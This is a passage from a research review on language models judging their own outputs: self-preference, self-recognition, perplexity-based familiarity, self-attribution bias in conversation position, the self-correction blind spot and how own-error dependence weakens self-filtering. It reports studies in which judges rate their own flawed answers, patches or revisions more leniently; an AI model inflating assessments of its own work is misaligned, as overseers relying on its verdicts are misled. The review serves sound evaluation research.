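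These checks make a link between recognition and preference more believable, but at least two other explanations remain possible. One is that the extra self-preference is a habit from the training, which an ordinary judge would not have. The authorship and quality questions look almost the same, since both require choosing between two summaries. A model that has just trained on 500 articles' worth of choosing its own summary may keep choosing it when asked about quality.

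Preference could also influence recognition, if a model answers the authorship question by picking the text it rates higher. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models showed no consistent self-recognition and chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. A recognition score would then partly measure preference, so the two scores would automatically rise and fall together. GPT-3.5's recognition and preference were already correlated before any fine-tuning, at 0.41 on the XSUM articles (on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one).

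Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove a cause, and that proving one would require interpretability tools that did not yet exist. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues have since found a pattern in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they could use to make the model claim or disown a text. Adjusting that pattern while the model grades would test for a cause more directly.

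### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Another way to test the effect of authorship is to change a text's label but not the text itself. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the other writer's summary, which was now labelled as theirs. The swap had no clear effect on their preferences for the CNN/DailyMail articles, or on Llama 2's preferences for either dataset.

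*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models selected text instead of writing it. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

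Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The remaining difference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. With labels, judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another language model, regardless of its actual source. Six of the ten judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. When the team repeated the test with written research proposals, the overall shift was smaller, about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

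Familiarity cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical text, so what a judge is told about authorship can bias it directly. Chae and colleagues also treat the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a judge should find its own selections most familiar. This second argument is weaker because familiarity depends heavily on wording, and every selection drew its wording from the same list. That removed most of what could have made one selection more familiar than another.

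Telling judges which model wrote each answer had almost no effect on their self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. With the names hidden, all eight favoured themselves, ranking their own answer an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions reduced this bias by 0.09 places.

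If these judges favoured their own answers because they partly recognized them, naming the author should have strengthened the bias, but it did not. They may have already fully recognized their answers, or favoured them for another reason, such as agreeing with the medical advice. The result does not contradict Chae and colleagues, because a model's name carries a reputation and the phrase "your own selection" does not.

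### Recognition in newer models

Most evaluations don't label texts by author, so a judge would have to recognize its own. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could do this. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, covering stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and answered whether it had written each one.

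A model that always said it hadn't written the text would be right 90% of the time, because only a tenth of the texts were its own. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When they had to choose the writer from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although these models had written only 40% of the texts.

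A model can have some ability to recognize its own text and still score below 90% on the yes-or-no question. If 10% of the texts are its own, a model that says "yes" to 40% of those and 20% of the others is twice as likely to claim its own work, yet its accuracy is only 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 76%. The score also depends on how willing a model is to claim any text. In one explanation, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because it would be wrong to claim authorship without being certain. The test that asked models to pick the author from a list gives stronger evidence against recognition, since "no" was not an option, but the heavy bias towards GPT and Claude would hide any weak ability.

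The results in Bai et al. and Panickssery et al. agree more than the papers' conclusions suggest. Models recognize their own text poorly when they see it alone, and some do better when they can compare it with another text.

Researchers can also test for recognition without asking the model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses a classifier on a model's internal activations to separate the model's news summaries from human ones. It compares this classifier with a simpler test based on how predictable each text is to the model. Predictability can therefore be a clue to authorship, which makes recognition hard to distinguish from familiarity.

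### Familiar text

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a judge reads "time to spare" and gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the judge was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. If it gives the words of "a comfortable margin" probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, the perplexity is 8. The two phrases mean much the same, but the first is more familiar to this judge. Models usually have lower perplexity on their own text, because they tend to write words to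 which they give a high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people voted between two models' replies. They first measured each judge's bias as

P(judge picks its own reply | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other reply | people picked that one)

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often when they prefer its own reply and when they prefer the other one. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (94.5%). They preferred the other reply in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.5%). Its bias was therefore 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520, the highest of the eight judges.

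Voting mistakes probably explain some of that gap. GPT-4 won 88% of these pairs, so even a few careless votes can distort the small group it lost. If people picked the worse reply in 5% of all the pairs, more than a third of GPT-4's 278 losses would be voting mistakes, and GPT-4 would have been right to prefer its own reply in those pairs.

To test familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the judge's perplexity for both replies, grouped the pairs by the size of the difference, and counted how often the judge and the human voters picked each reply. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more predictable reply more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the results were also about the same at a given difference in perplexity, whether or not the pair included the judge's own reply. Predictable replies had an advantage even when the judge had not written them, as the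 familiarity explanation predicts.

The familiarity explanation has not been tested on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, or on GPT-3.5, because the researchers could not obtain perplexities for either model. A follow-up with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models found that they also relied on perplexity more than people did, but the dataset had no human votes on those models' own replies.

OASST-Pythia-12B, one of the smaller models, fits this explanation badly. It favoured predictable text more strongly than people did, yet slightly underrated its own replies. A preference for predictable text is evidently not always enough to make a judge favour its own writing.

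### Testing both explanations on the same judgments

Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity and recognition on the nine open-weight judges in their rubric study. To test familiarity, they sorted all the outputs given to each judge into four equal groups by perplexity, from most to least predictable, and recalculated their false-acceptance ratio (own text against unrelated models' text) within each group. To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output, then split its own outputs by the answer.

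| Test | Most predictable quarter | Own text, recognized | Own text, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

If familiarity fully explained the bias, judges would treat their own text like other equally predictable text, and the ratios in the second column would be about 1. The ratio was clearly higher on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity does not fully explain the bias for code. It was only 3% above 1 on HealthBench and no higher than 1 on IFEval. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to give reliable ratios. The grouping is also rough, because a judge's own text could still be the most predictable within its quarter.

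On LiveCodeBench, judges were much more lenient with their own failing programs when they recognized them, and stricter than usual when they did not. On IFEval, the difference between recognized and unrecognized text was within the margin of error. On HealthBench, judges treated their own text like anyone else's when they recognized it, and were stricter when they did not. This looks more like a penalty for work they took to be someone else's than favouritism towards their own.

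The direction of cause is again uncertain. If a faulty program looks right to a judge, the judge may both claim it as its own and wrongly pass it. Recognition and leniency would then be correlated without one causing the other. Length may also play a part. Across all 12 judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio rose from 0.90 for a judge's shortest outputs to 5.32 for its longest, possibly because long programs are harder to check.

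### Disguising the author

If judges favour text because they recognize it, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Models chose an option and gave a reason for it, and a judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers kept only the pairs where exactly one answer was correct and the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. When the judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer it if it also recognized the answer as its own, with a correlation of 0.63.

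A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five original judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and so did four judges added later. Mistral-Small-24B improved from 27% to 34% and Kimi-K2 from 29% to 32%. Most of the problem remained, since Kimi-K2 still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Overall recognition among the four added judges fell by one to three points.

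The word swaps don't seem to have lowered judges' preference for their own answers by making those answers worse. When judges compared the same texts but had written neither, the swaps affected their choices much less. Thirty human annotators, who compared 500 answers before and after the swaps, found no difference in quality.

These checks do not rule out familiarity as the cause. Mahbub and Feng borrowed the idea of swapping words from programs that detect machine-written text. Those programs work because small edits tend to raise a model's perplexity more on its own text than on other text. Swapping two words therefore makes an answer less familiar, especially to the model that wrote it, and both explanations predict that the model will then rate it lower.

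The researchers got similar results with code. They had another model rewrite programs in a different style and kept the versions that gave the same outputs in every test. Two Llama judges compared these programs with the work of six other models. The judges got better at rejecting their own faulty programs in eight of the 12 pairings and no worse in the other four. The bias sometimes fell without a drop in recognition. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score stayed at about 14%. The samples were small, but in this pairing the restyling must have reduced the bias through something other than the measured recognition.

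### When both answers sound like the judge

Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Both recognition and harmful self-preference increased, although they should have fallen if style were the only cue.

Their explanation is that the judge could still tell the answers apart by their content. When style no longer distinguished them, it chose the answer it agreed with and also identified that answer as its own. In the bus example, the judge could rewrite a competitor's correct answer in its own style, but the answer would still be 65 minutes. If the judge adds 40 and 25 and gets 55, it will still prefer the answer of 55.

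The explanation is plausible, though paraphrasing may also have made some competitors' answers worse, and the human check covered only the synonym swaps. Familiarity also depends on more than style. A judge that would have written "55" gives "65" a low probability, so perplexity partly reflects disagreement about facts.

To set style against content, the researchers paired the judge's chosen option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, accepted the correct option more often when they had written the reason for it. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Style therefore seems to influence strong judges even when it goes against their original choice, although a strong model may also write a more convincing reason.

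Disguising an answer's style can remove only part of the bias. It can stop the judge from favouring familiar or recognizable wording, but the judge still has to read the content, and it tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself.

Swapping synonyms to reduce the bias takes little effort but has mixed results. It can also make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is right. Across cases where the judge's own answer was right and cases where it was wrong, overall accuracy improved for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with a serious bias towards its own wrong answers. In all these tests the judge chose between two answers, so they do not show whether the method would help a filter that scores each revision alone.

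## Judging a revision in the conversation that produced it

Researchers have swapped synonyms in an answer while leaving it in the same place in the conversation. They have also kept the wording the same and presented the answer either as the judge's own earlier reply or as a user's message, and this change alone can alter the verdict.

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with tags that mark where each turn starts and whether it belongs to the user or the model. A developer who asks for a rating as a follow-up question leaves the revision under the model's own tag. A developer who pastes the revision into a fresh conversation puts it under the user's tag, and the model has no record of having written it. For the bus answer, the two prompts hold these parts:

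| Part of the prompt | Follow-up in the same conversation | Fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's question | in the user's first turn | in the user's only turn |
| First answer and critique | in the model's earlier turns | left out |
| Revised answer | in the model's latest turn | in the user's only turn |
| Instruction to rate the answer | in the user's next turn | in the user's only turn |

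### One patch in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how much a text's position in the conversation affects its rating. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate a text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own work. Self-preference involves comparing different texts, but self-attribution bias concerns ratings of the same text, so neither style nor quality can explain a change in the rating.

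The team compared three formats. In the baseline, the text appears in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, a single instruction asks the model to write something and rate it in the same reply. The team counts ten models but lists 11, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5.

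The researchers also varied who actually wrote the text. In an on-policy test, the judge rates text it generated itself. In an off-policy test, the text comes from another model or a person, but the researchers can still insert it under the judge's tag as if the judge had written it.

In the code experiment, models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) for real software issues from the SWE-bench collection, then rated each patch's correctness on a scale up to 10. The projects' own tests supplied the gold labels. To get enough wrong patches, the team chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve.

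The team summarized the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

Suppose a judge rates three passing patches 9, 8 and 6, and three failing patches 5, 4 and 2. All nine pairs of a passing and a failing patch are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge gives the best failing patch two extra points, its score of 7 is higher than the lowest passing patch's 6. Eight of the nine pairs are then in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.89. A filter with a pass mark of 7 would accept that failing patch.

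When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it misordered about 1 in 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, or about 8 and 11 misordered pairs in 100. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones in these two formats, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

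AUROC may understate the damage to a filter, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If the judge in the example added two points to every patch's rating, the AUROC would stay at 1, but the failing patch would reach the pass mark. However, most of the failing patches were probably easy to spot, since the baseline AUROC was 0.99, so the size of the drop may differ on harder material.

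### Why prewritten test answers can hide the bias

There was no drop when a different model had written the patch. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats, even though the conversation presented them as Claude's own. If the follow-up wording alone raised ratings, Claude's AUROC should have fallen too. This comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, but Khullar and colleagues also paired every judge with every writer, and the inflation was largest when the two were the same model.

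A developer could easily miss this problem, because judges are usually tested on prewritten answers with known labels. In this experiment, such a test would have shown an AUROC of 0.99 for a follow-up prompt that scored only 0.89 to 0.92 on the model's own patches.

The pattern is less consistent outside code. When the team inserted other people's essays on ethical questions as the judge's own, the average effect ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it with Gemma 3 27B. Seven of ten models were harsher on average towards essays presented as their own.

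Explicit authorship labels had little effect. In fresh conversations, the team told judges that a patch was their own work, told them that another model had written it, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average harmfulness ratings for the code typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. Chae and colleagues' labels also moved ratings by less than half a point, though on a shorter scale. In the code tests, position had a much larger effect than labels.

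Position and real authorship may matter together because a model responds to each of them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other models had written to 20 prompts. They measured its entropy, which is high when a model is unsure what word comes next. Entropy was lower on its own answers than on the other models' answers, and lower still when the answers were in the model's turn. The pretrained version of the same model showed no clear effect of authorship and only a modest effect of position. Entropy measures confidence about the next word, not leniency in grading, so this is a plausible but undemonstrated source of self-attribution bias.

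### The self-correction blind spot

Another line of research tests whether a model corrects a mistake without being told to look for one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In the published example, the user asks for 1 + 1. In one version, Tsui starts the model's reply with the answer 3 and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message also includes the wrong answer. The model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

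The test had 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 harder solutions containing mistakes that language models had really made. Accuracy was the share of cases in which the model still reached the right final answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

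Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4% of the school maths errors when they were in the user's message and 65.5% when they were in its own reply. Its blind spot on this set, the relative drop in its recovery rate, was about 33% (1 − 0.655/0.974).

Across 14 open-weight models that answered without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. A model with a large blind spot may also be bad at correcting errors wherever they appear. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89% on the hardest set, and it recovered from only 18% of those errors even when they came from the user.

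Some models outside this group had smaller blind spots. Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models trained to reason at length before answering had small or sometimes negative blind spots, where negative means that the model recovered more often from errors in its own reply. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary fine-tuning examples show polished answers and typically contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that would signal a change of mind, whereas examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning-model examples, its blind spot fell by 76%, although almost none of the examples were about maths.

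Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that distinguishes an error in its own turn from one in the user's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for the user's errors raised the model's accuracy on school maths errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the role tag itself suppresses some corrections, at least in small models.

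Tsui's experiment is weaker evidence about judges. Tsui did not ask the models to check anything, and a wrong answer from a user gives a model an obvious occasion to object, which it lacks when the error is partway through its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role tag from that of starting a new turn.

### When the model is told to look for mistakes

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to the judge's situation by always telling the model to check for errors. They planted a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 in the model's own reasoning, then told it to audit that reasoning and name anything wrong. In other versions, they gave the same instruction but put an exact copy of the false step in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly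 rejected the step.

Copying the false step into a user's message raised Claude Sonnet 4's correction rate on maths problems from 53% to 93%, GPT-4o's from 40% to 90%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0% to 60%. In 10 of 12 model-task pairings, at least one position outside the model's own reasoning brought a significant gain. Repeating the step inside that reasoning barely helped Qwen2.5-72B, so the copy did not work merely by drawing attention to the step. The samples were small, with about 30 problems per pairing, and included only problems on which the model had failed to correct itself unprompted.

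The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false step, so moving it hardly changed their final answers. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that models can check such a claim but have trouble treating part of their own reasoning as something to reject. A judge of the bus answer has to do both, working out that the sum is 65 and marking down the answer that gives 55.

This may explain why planted text was enough to produce an effect in Chen, Su and colleagues' experiment but not in Khullar and colleagues' code experiment. Khullar and colleagues' prompt pointed to a whole patch and asked the model to rate it, while Chen, Su and colleagues' models had to find one bad step in a chain of reasoning. If this explanation is right, a follow-up prompt that quotes the answer to be judged should remove some of this handicap, though not the part that depends on the model having actually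 written the answer.

### Reviewing in a separate session

The obvious remedy is to judge the revision in a fresh conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy on finished documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed every document three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

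Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found). F1 is low if either is low. The p-values come from comparing each condition with a fresh session that contains only the document. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Review condition | Precision | Recall | F1 | p-value |
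|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | – |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, document and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The only condition the fresh session clearly beat was a second review in the original session. Its 1.5-point lead over a single review there could easily be chance. The fresh session reported fewer false problems but also found slightly fewer real errors.

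These figures replace stronger ones from the first version of the paper, which put the single review's F1 at about 24.5% and reported the fresh session's advantage as significant. Song later found that, in one of the three single-review runs, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the findings were genuine model output and dropped the run. The p-value would have been 0.043 with that run included. A follow-up paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), still has the old figures.

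The comparison has other weaknesses. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, while the answer key was in Korean, which may have lowered the fresh reviews' scores. No raw transcripts are available for any of the conditions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song adds that the two main conditions differ in whether the reviewer sees the original request. When the fresh reviewer did see it, it had a lower F1 than the single review in the original session, though Song did not test this difference.

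The planted errors are a further limitation. Claude wrote both the documents and the errors, but it made the errors deliberately, so the results may not carry over to mistakes a model makes while trying to write a correct document.

### What a fresh conversation leaves in place

Judging the bus answer in a fresh conversation removes the first answer, the critique and the model's own tag from the judge's context. This probably helps, because a judge with access to the original conversation may reward the revision for adding the working and margin requested in the critique, without checking the sum. The developer still has to include the traveller's question, because the judge needs the flight and bus times.

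Moving an answer to a fresh conversation doesn't change its wording, so it is as familiar to the judge as before. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's test, Llama's own answers still stood out when they appeared in a user's turn. Panickssery and colleagues also showed their judges the summaries in separate prompts, so a fresh conversation does not remove the kind of self-preference they measured.

The model's knowledge also stays the same, so it may repeat the incorrect sum. Own-error dependence can therefore persist even without the earlier conversation.

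Tsui has the most direct evidence of how many mistakes remain uncorrected in a fresh conversation. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had made real mistakes in maths and factual questions and left them uncorrected. When Tsui moved those mistakes into a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, far fewer than the 64.5% blind spot for planted errors would suggest. A judge might do somewhat better, since it only has to reject a wrong answer and not replace it, and larger models might too.

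## Whether the errors a model makes are the errors it misses

When a model judges its own text, the harm from repeating its mistakes depends on how the filter works and on how often the errors it misses as a judge are the same ones it makes as a writer.

### When the judge wrote both answers

Self-preference should do less harm when a judge compares its revision with its original answer than when it scores the revision against a fixed pass mark, because it wrote both answers and favors both. This is based on logic rather than experiment. Suppose the judge adds 1.5 points to anything it wrote, and would otherwise give the original a 5 and the revision a 6. It now gives them 6.5 and 7.5, so the revision still wins by one point. But if the pass mark is 7, the bonus lets a revision pass that would otherwise have failed.

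The bonus a model gives its own answers cancels out of a comparison only if both answers get the same amount. The revision may get more if the judge finds its wording more predictable than the original's, or if the prompt describes it as an improved version. Even an equal bonus can hide a difference at the top of the scale, since a one-point bonus on a 10-point scale turns scores of 9 and 10 into a tie.

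Shared mistakes harm both kinds of verdict because they change the judge's estimate of quality. Suppose the model's first answer correctly gave the traveller five minutes to spare, and the revision changed this to 15. A judge that makes the same mistake and gets 55 would think the revision had fixed an error, so it would prefer the revision to the original and also pass it against a fixed mark.

### What a filter does to the share of good answers

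Let a be the share of revisions that are good before filtering, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. Good revisions that pass make up aT of the total, and flawed ones that pass make up (1 − a)F, so

accuracy of accepted revisions = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

Suppose 70 out of 100 revisions are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones (T = 0.9) and 30% of the flawed ones (F = 0.3). It then accepts 63 good revisions and 9 flawed ones, so 87.5% of the 72 accepted revisions are good. The verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted revisions minus the accuracy of all revisions, is 17.5 percentage points. Filtering also discards seven good revisions.

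The formula is easier to interpret in odds, meaning the number of good revisions for each flawed one:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × T/F

In the example, the odds start at 70 to 30, or 2.33, and triple to 7 because T is three times F. Filtering helps only if T exceeds F. If they are equal, the odds stay the same and the training set just gets smaller. If T is lower, the accepted revisions are worse on average than the full set. A judge that accepts every good revision and 90% of the flawed ones raises accuracy from 70% to only 72.2%.

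The share of accepted items that are correct also depends on how many were correct before filtering. Lu and colleagues' maths filter had a T almost twice its F, but only about 30% of its items were correct to begin with, so most of the items it accepted were still wrong.

Own-error dependence raises F. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues measured it in six models and found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the judge had written that answer itself. The table below applies these two multipliers, and an intermediate value of 4, to the example. An F of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 1.71, or an F of 63.2%.

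| Odds of false acceptance multiplied by | F | Flawed revisions accepted, out of 30 | Accuracy of accepted revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no own-error dependence) | 30.0% | 9.0 | 87.5% |
| 2.32 | 49.9% | 15.0 | 80.8% |
| 4 | 63.2% | 18.9 | 76.9% |
| 8.53 | 78.5% | 23.6 | 72.8% |

These figures are illustrative, with invented starting values and T held at 0.9 throughout. At the highest multiplier, the filter loses most of its value, improving the initial 70% only to 72.8%. At a multiplier of 21, F would equal T and the filter would do nothing.

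### Six models judging one another's mistakes

Jin and colleagues tested small open-weight vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Three were general models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal) and three were medical ones (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B). All six answered questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. The questions came from five datasets, and a text-only model supplied the gold labels by comparing each answer with the dataset's reference answer. Its labels matched a human expert's on 98 of 100 answers.

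Each model first judged its own answers in a fresh conversation, where it saw the image, the question and the proposed answer and replied that the answer was correct or incorrect. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. (The paper's breakdown by dataset averages 72.9% instead.) Their balanced accuracy, the average of T and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55%. That implies a T of about 81%, only slightly higher than the F of 71%.

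Because these rates are so close together, self-filtering achieves very little. In a sample of 6,000 of the models' answers, 41% were correct. According to the formula, a filter with the average rates would raise that share to only about 45%.

General leniency accounts for some of this. The team took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer and gave it a different answer to the same question, which it also accepted in 187 cases. The two answers were "yes" and "no" in 68 of the 255 cases, and it accepted both in 63 of those. Phi-4-Multimodal was the strictest of the six judges, so this leniency is probably at least as common in the others.

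To find out whether authorship also mattered, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, covering 4,646 questions, and had each model judge all of them. Any acceptance among the resulting 122,364 verdicts was therefore a mistake. Each judgment was made in a fresh conversation with the same prompt, which did not name the model that wrote the answer.

### How the regression isolates the judge's own errors

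Raw acceptance rates cannot show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own errors, because some judges are more lenient than others and some generators make more convincing mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 judges with 15 generators and found that the generator's strength greatly affected how many wrong answers the judges caught. A strong model could therefore look lenient towards itself when it is not. Pombal and colleagues had the same concern about GPT-5.

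Jin and colleagues separated these influences with a logistic regression, which breaks the logarithm of the odds into a sum:

log odds of acceptance = judge + writer + dataset + own answer + adjustments

The judge term measures how readily a judge accepts wrong answers in general, and the writer term measures how readily judges in general accept a given writer's wrong answers. Each judge has a separate own-answer term, which applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model. The adjustments allow for differences between questions and between individual inputs, and for questions on which a particular judge is unusually lenient or strict.

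Suppose a judge accepts half of other models' wrong answers, which is odds of 1, and other judges accept this judge's wrong answers at twice the odds for other models' wrong answers. If authorship made no difference, the judge should accept its own wrong answers at odds of 2, or 67% of the time. If it accepts 80% of them, the odds are 4, and the own-answer odds ratio is 4/2 = 2.

All six judges had an odds ratio clearly above 1. In a separate test, the team gave the judges 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and measured, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models'.

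| Judge | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
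| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |

The judges accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. The difference of 7.1 points is statistically significant (confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). However, it was not significant for any individual judge when expressed as an odds ratio and corrected for testing six judges, and the ratio was slightly below 1 for four of them. This suggests that a large part of own-error dependence may be a general tendency for judges to accept their own answers, whether right or wrong.

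Holding T fixed in the filter example therefore understates the accuracies. If the odds of accepting a good revision rise by the same factor as the odds of accepting a flawed one, the three accuracies become 81.7%, 78.2% and 74.6%, one to two points higher. The gain is small because T was already close to its limit.

The largest multiplier probably also exaggerates the damage in another way. With an F of 0.3, an odds ratio of 8.53 adds 48.5 points, but MedGemma's measured excess in the second test was 13 points. The ratio describes one judge's verdict on a given question after all the adjustments, and such ratios tend to shrink when averaged over questions. MedGemma also accepts wrong answers so often that its acceptance rate has less room to rise. If the example's F rises by the average excess of 17.6 points and T stays the same, accuracy is 81.5%, close to the mildest case in the table.

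### The same mistake or the same style

The odds ratio shows that authorship predicts acceptance, but not why. Jin and colleagues list shared blind spots and answer style as possible causes. The adjustment for each question and judge accounts for a judge's general weakness on a question, but not for its tendency to favor one particular wrong answer. A judge that misidentifies the organ in a scan as the liver will accept "liver" from itself and reject "spleen" from another model, even if it has no preference for its own text.

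A further test supports the idea that a model makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. The models re-answered 1,503 of the questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers. They gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 75.7% of cases, a different wrong or unclear answer in 16.0%, and the right answer in only 8.3%. Some of this repetition may be mechanical, because models with little randomness in their output tend to repeat themselves. Even so, there is no obvious reason why a model acting as judge would reject an answer it would give again.

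Unlike Roytburg and colleagues in one of their checks, Jin and colleagues did not match wrong answers by content, so they cannot fully separate the two causes. They found that wrong answers often remained approved when the team reused the verdicts as feedback for more rounds, and that a narrower visual check caught more of these answers.

### How far image questions generalize

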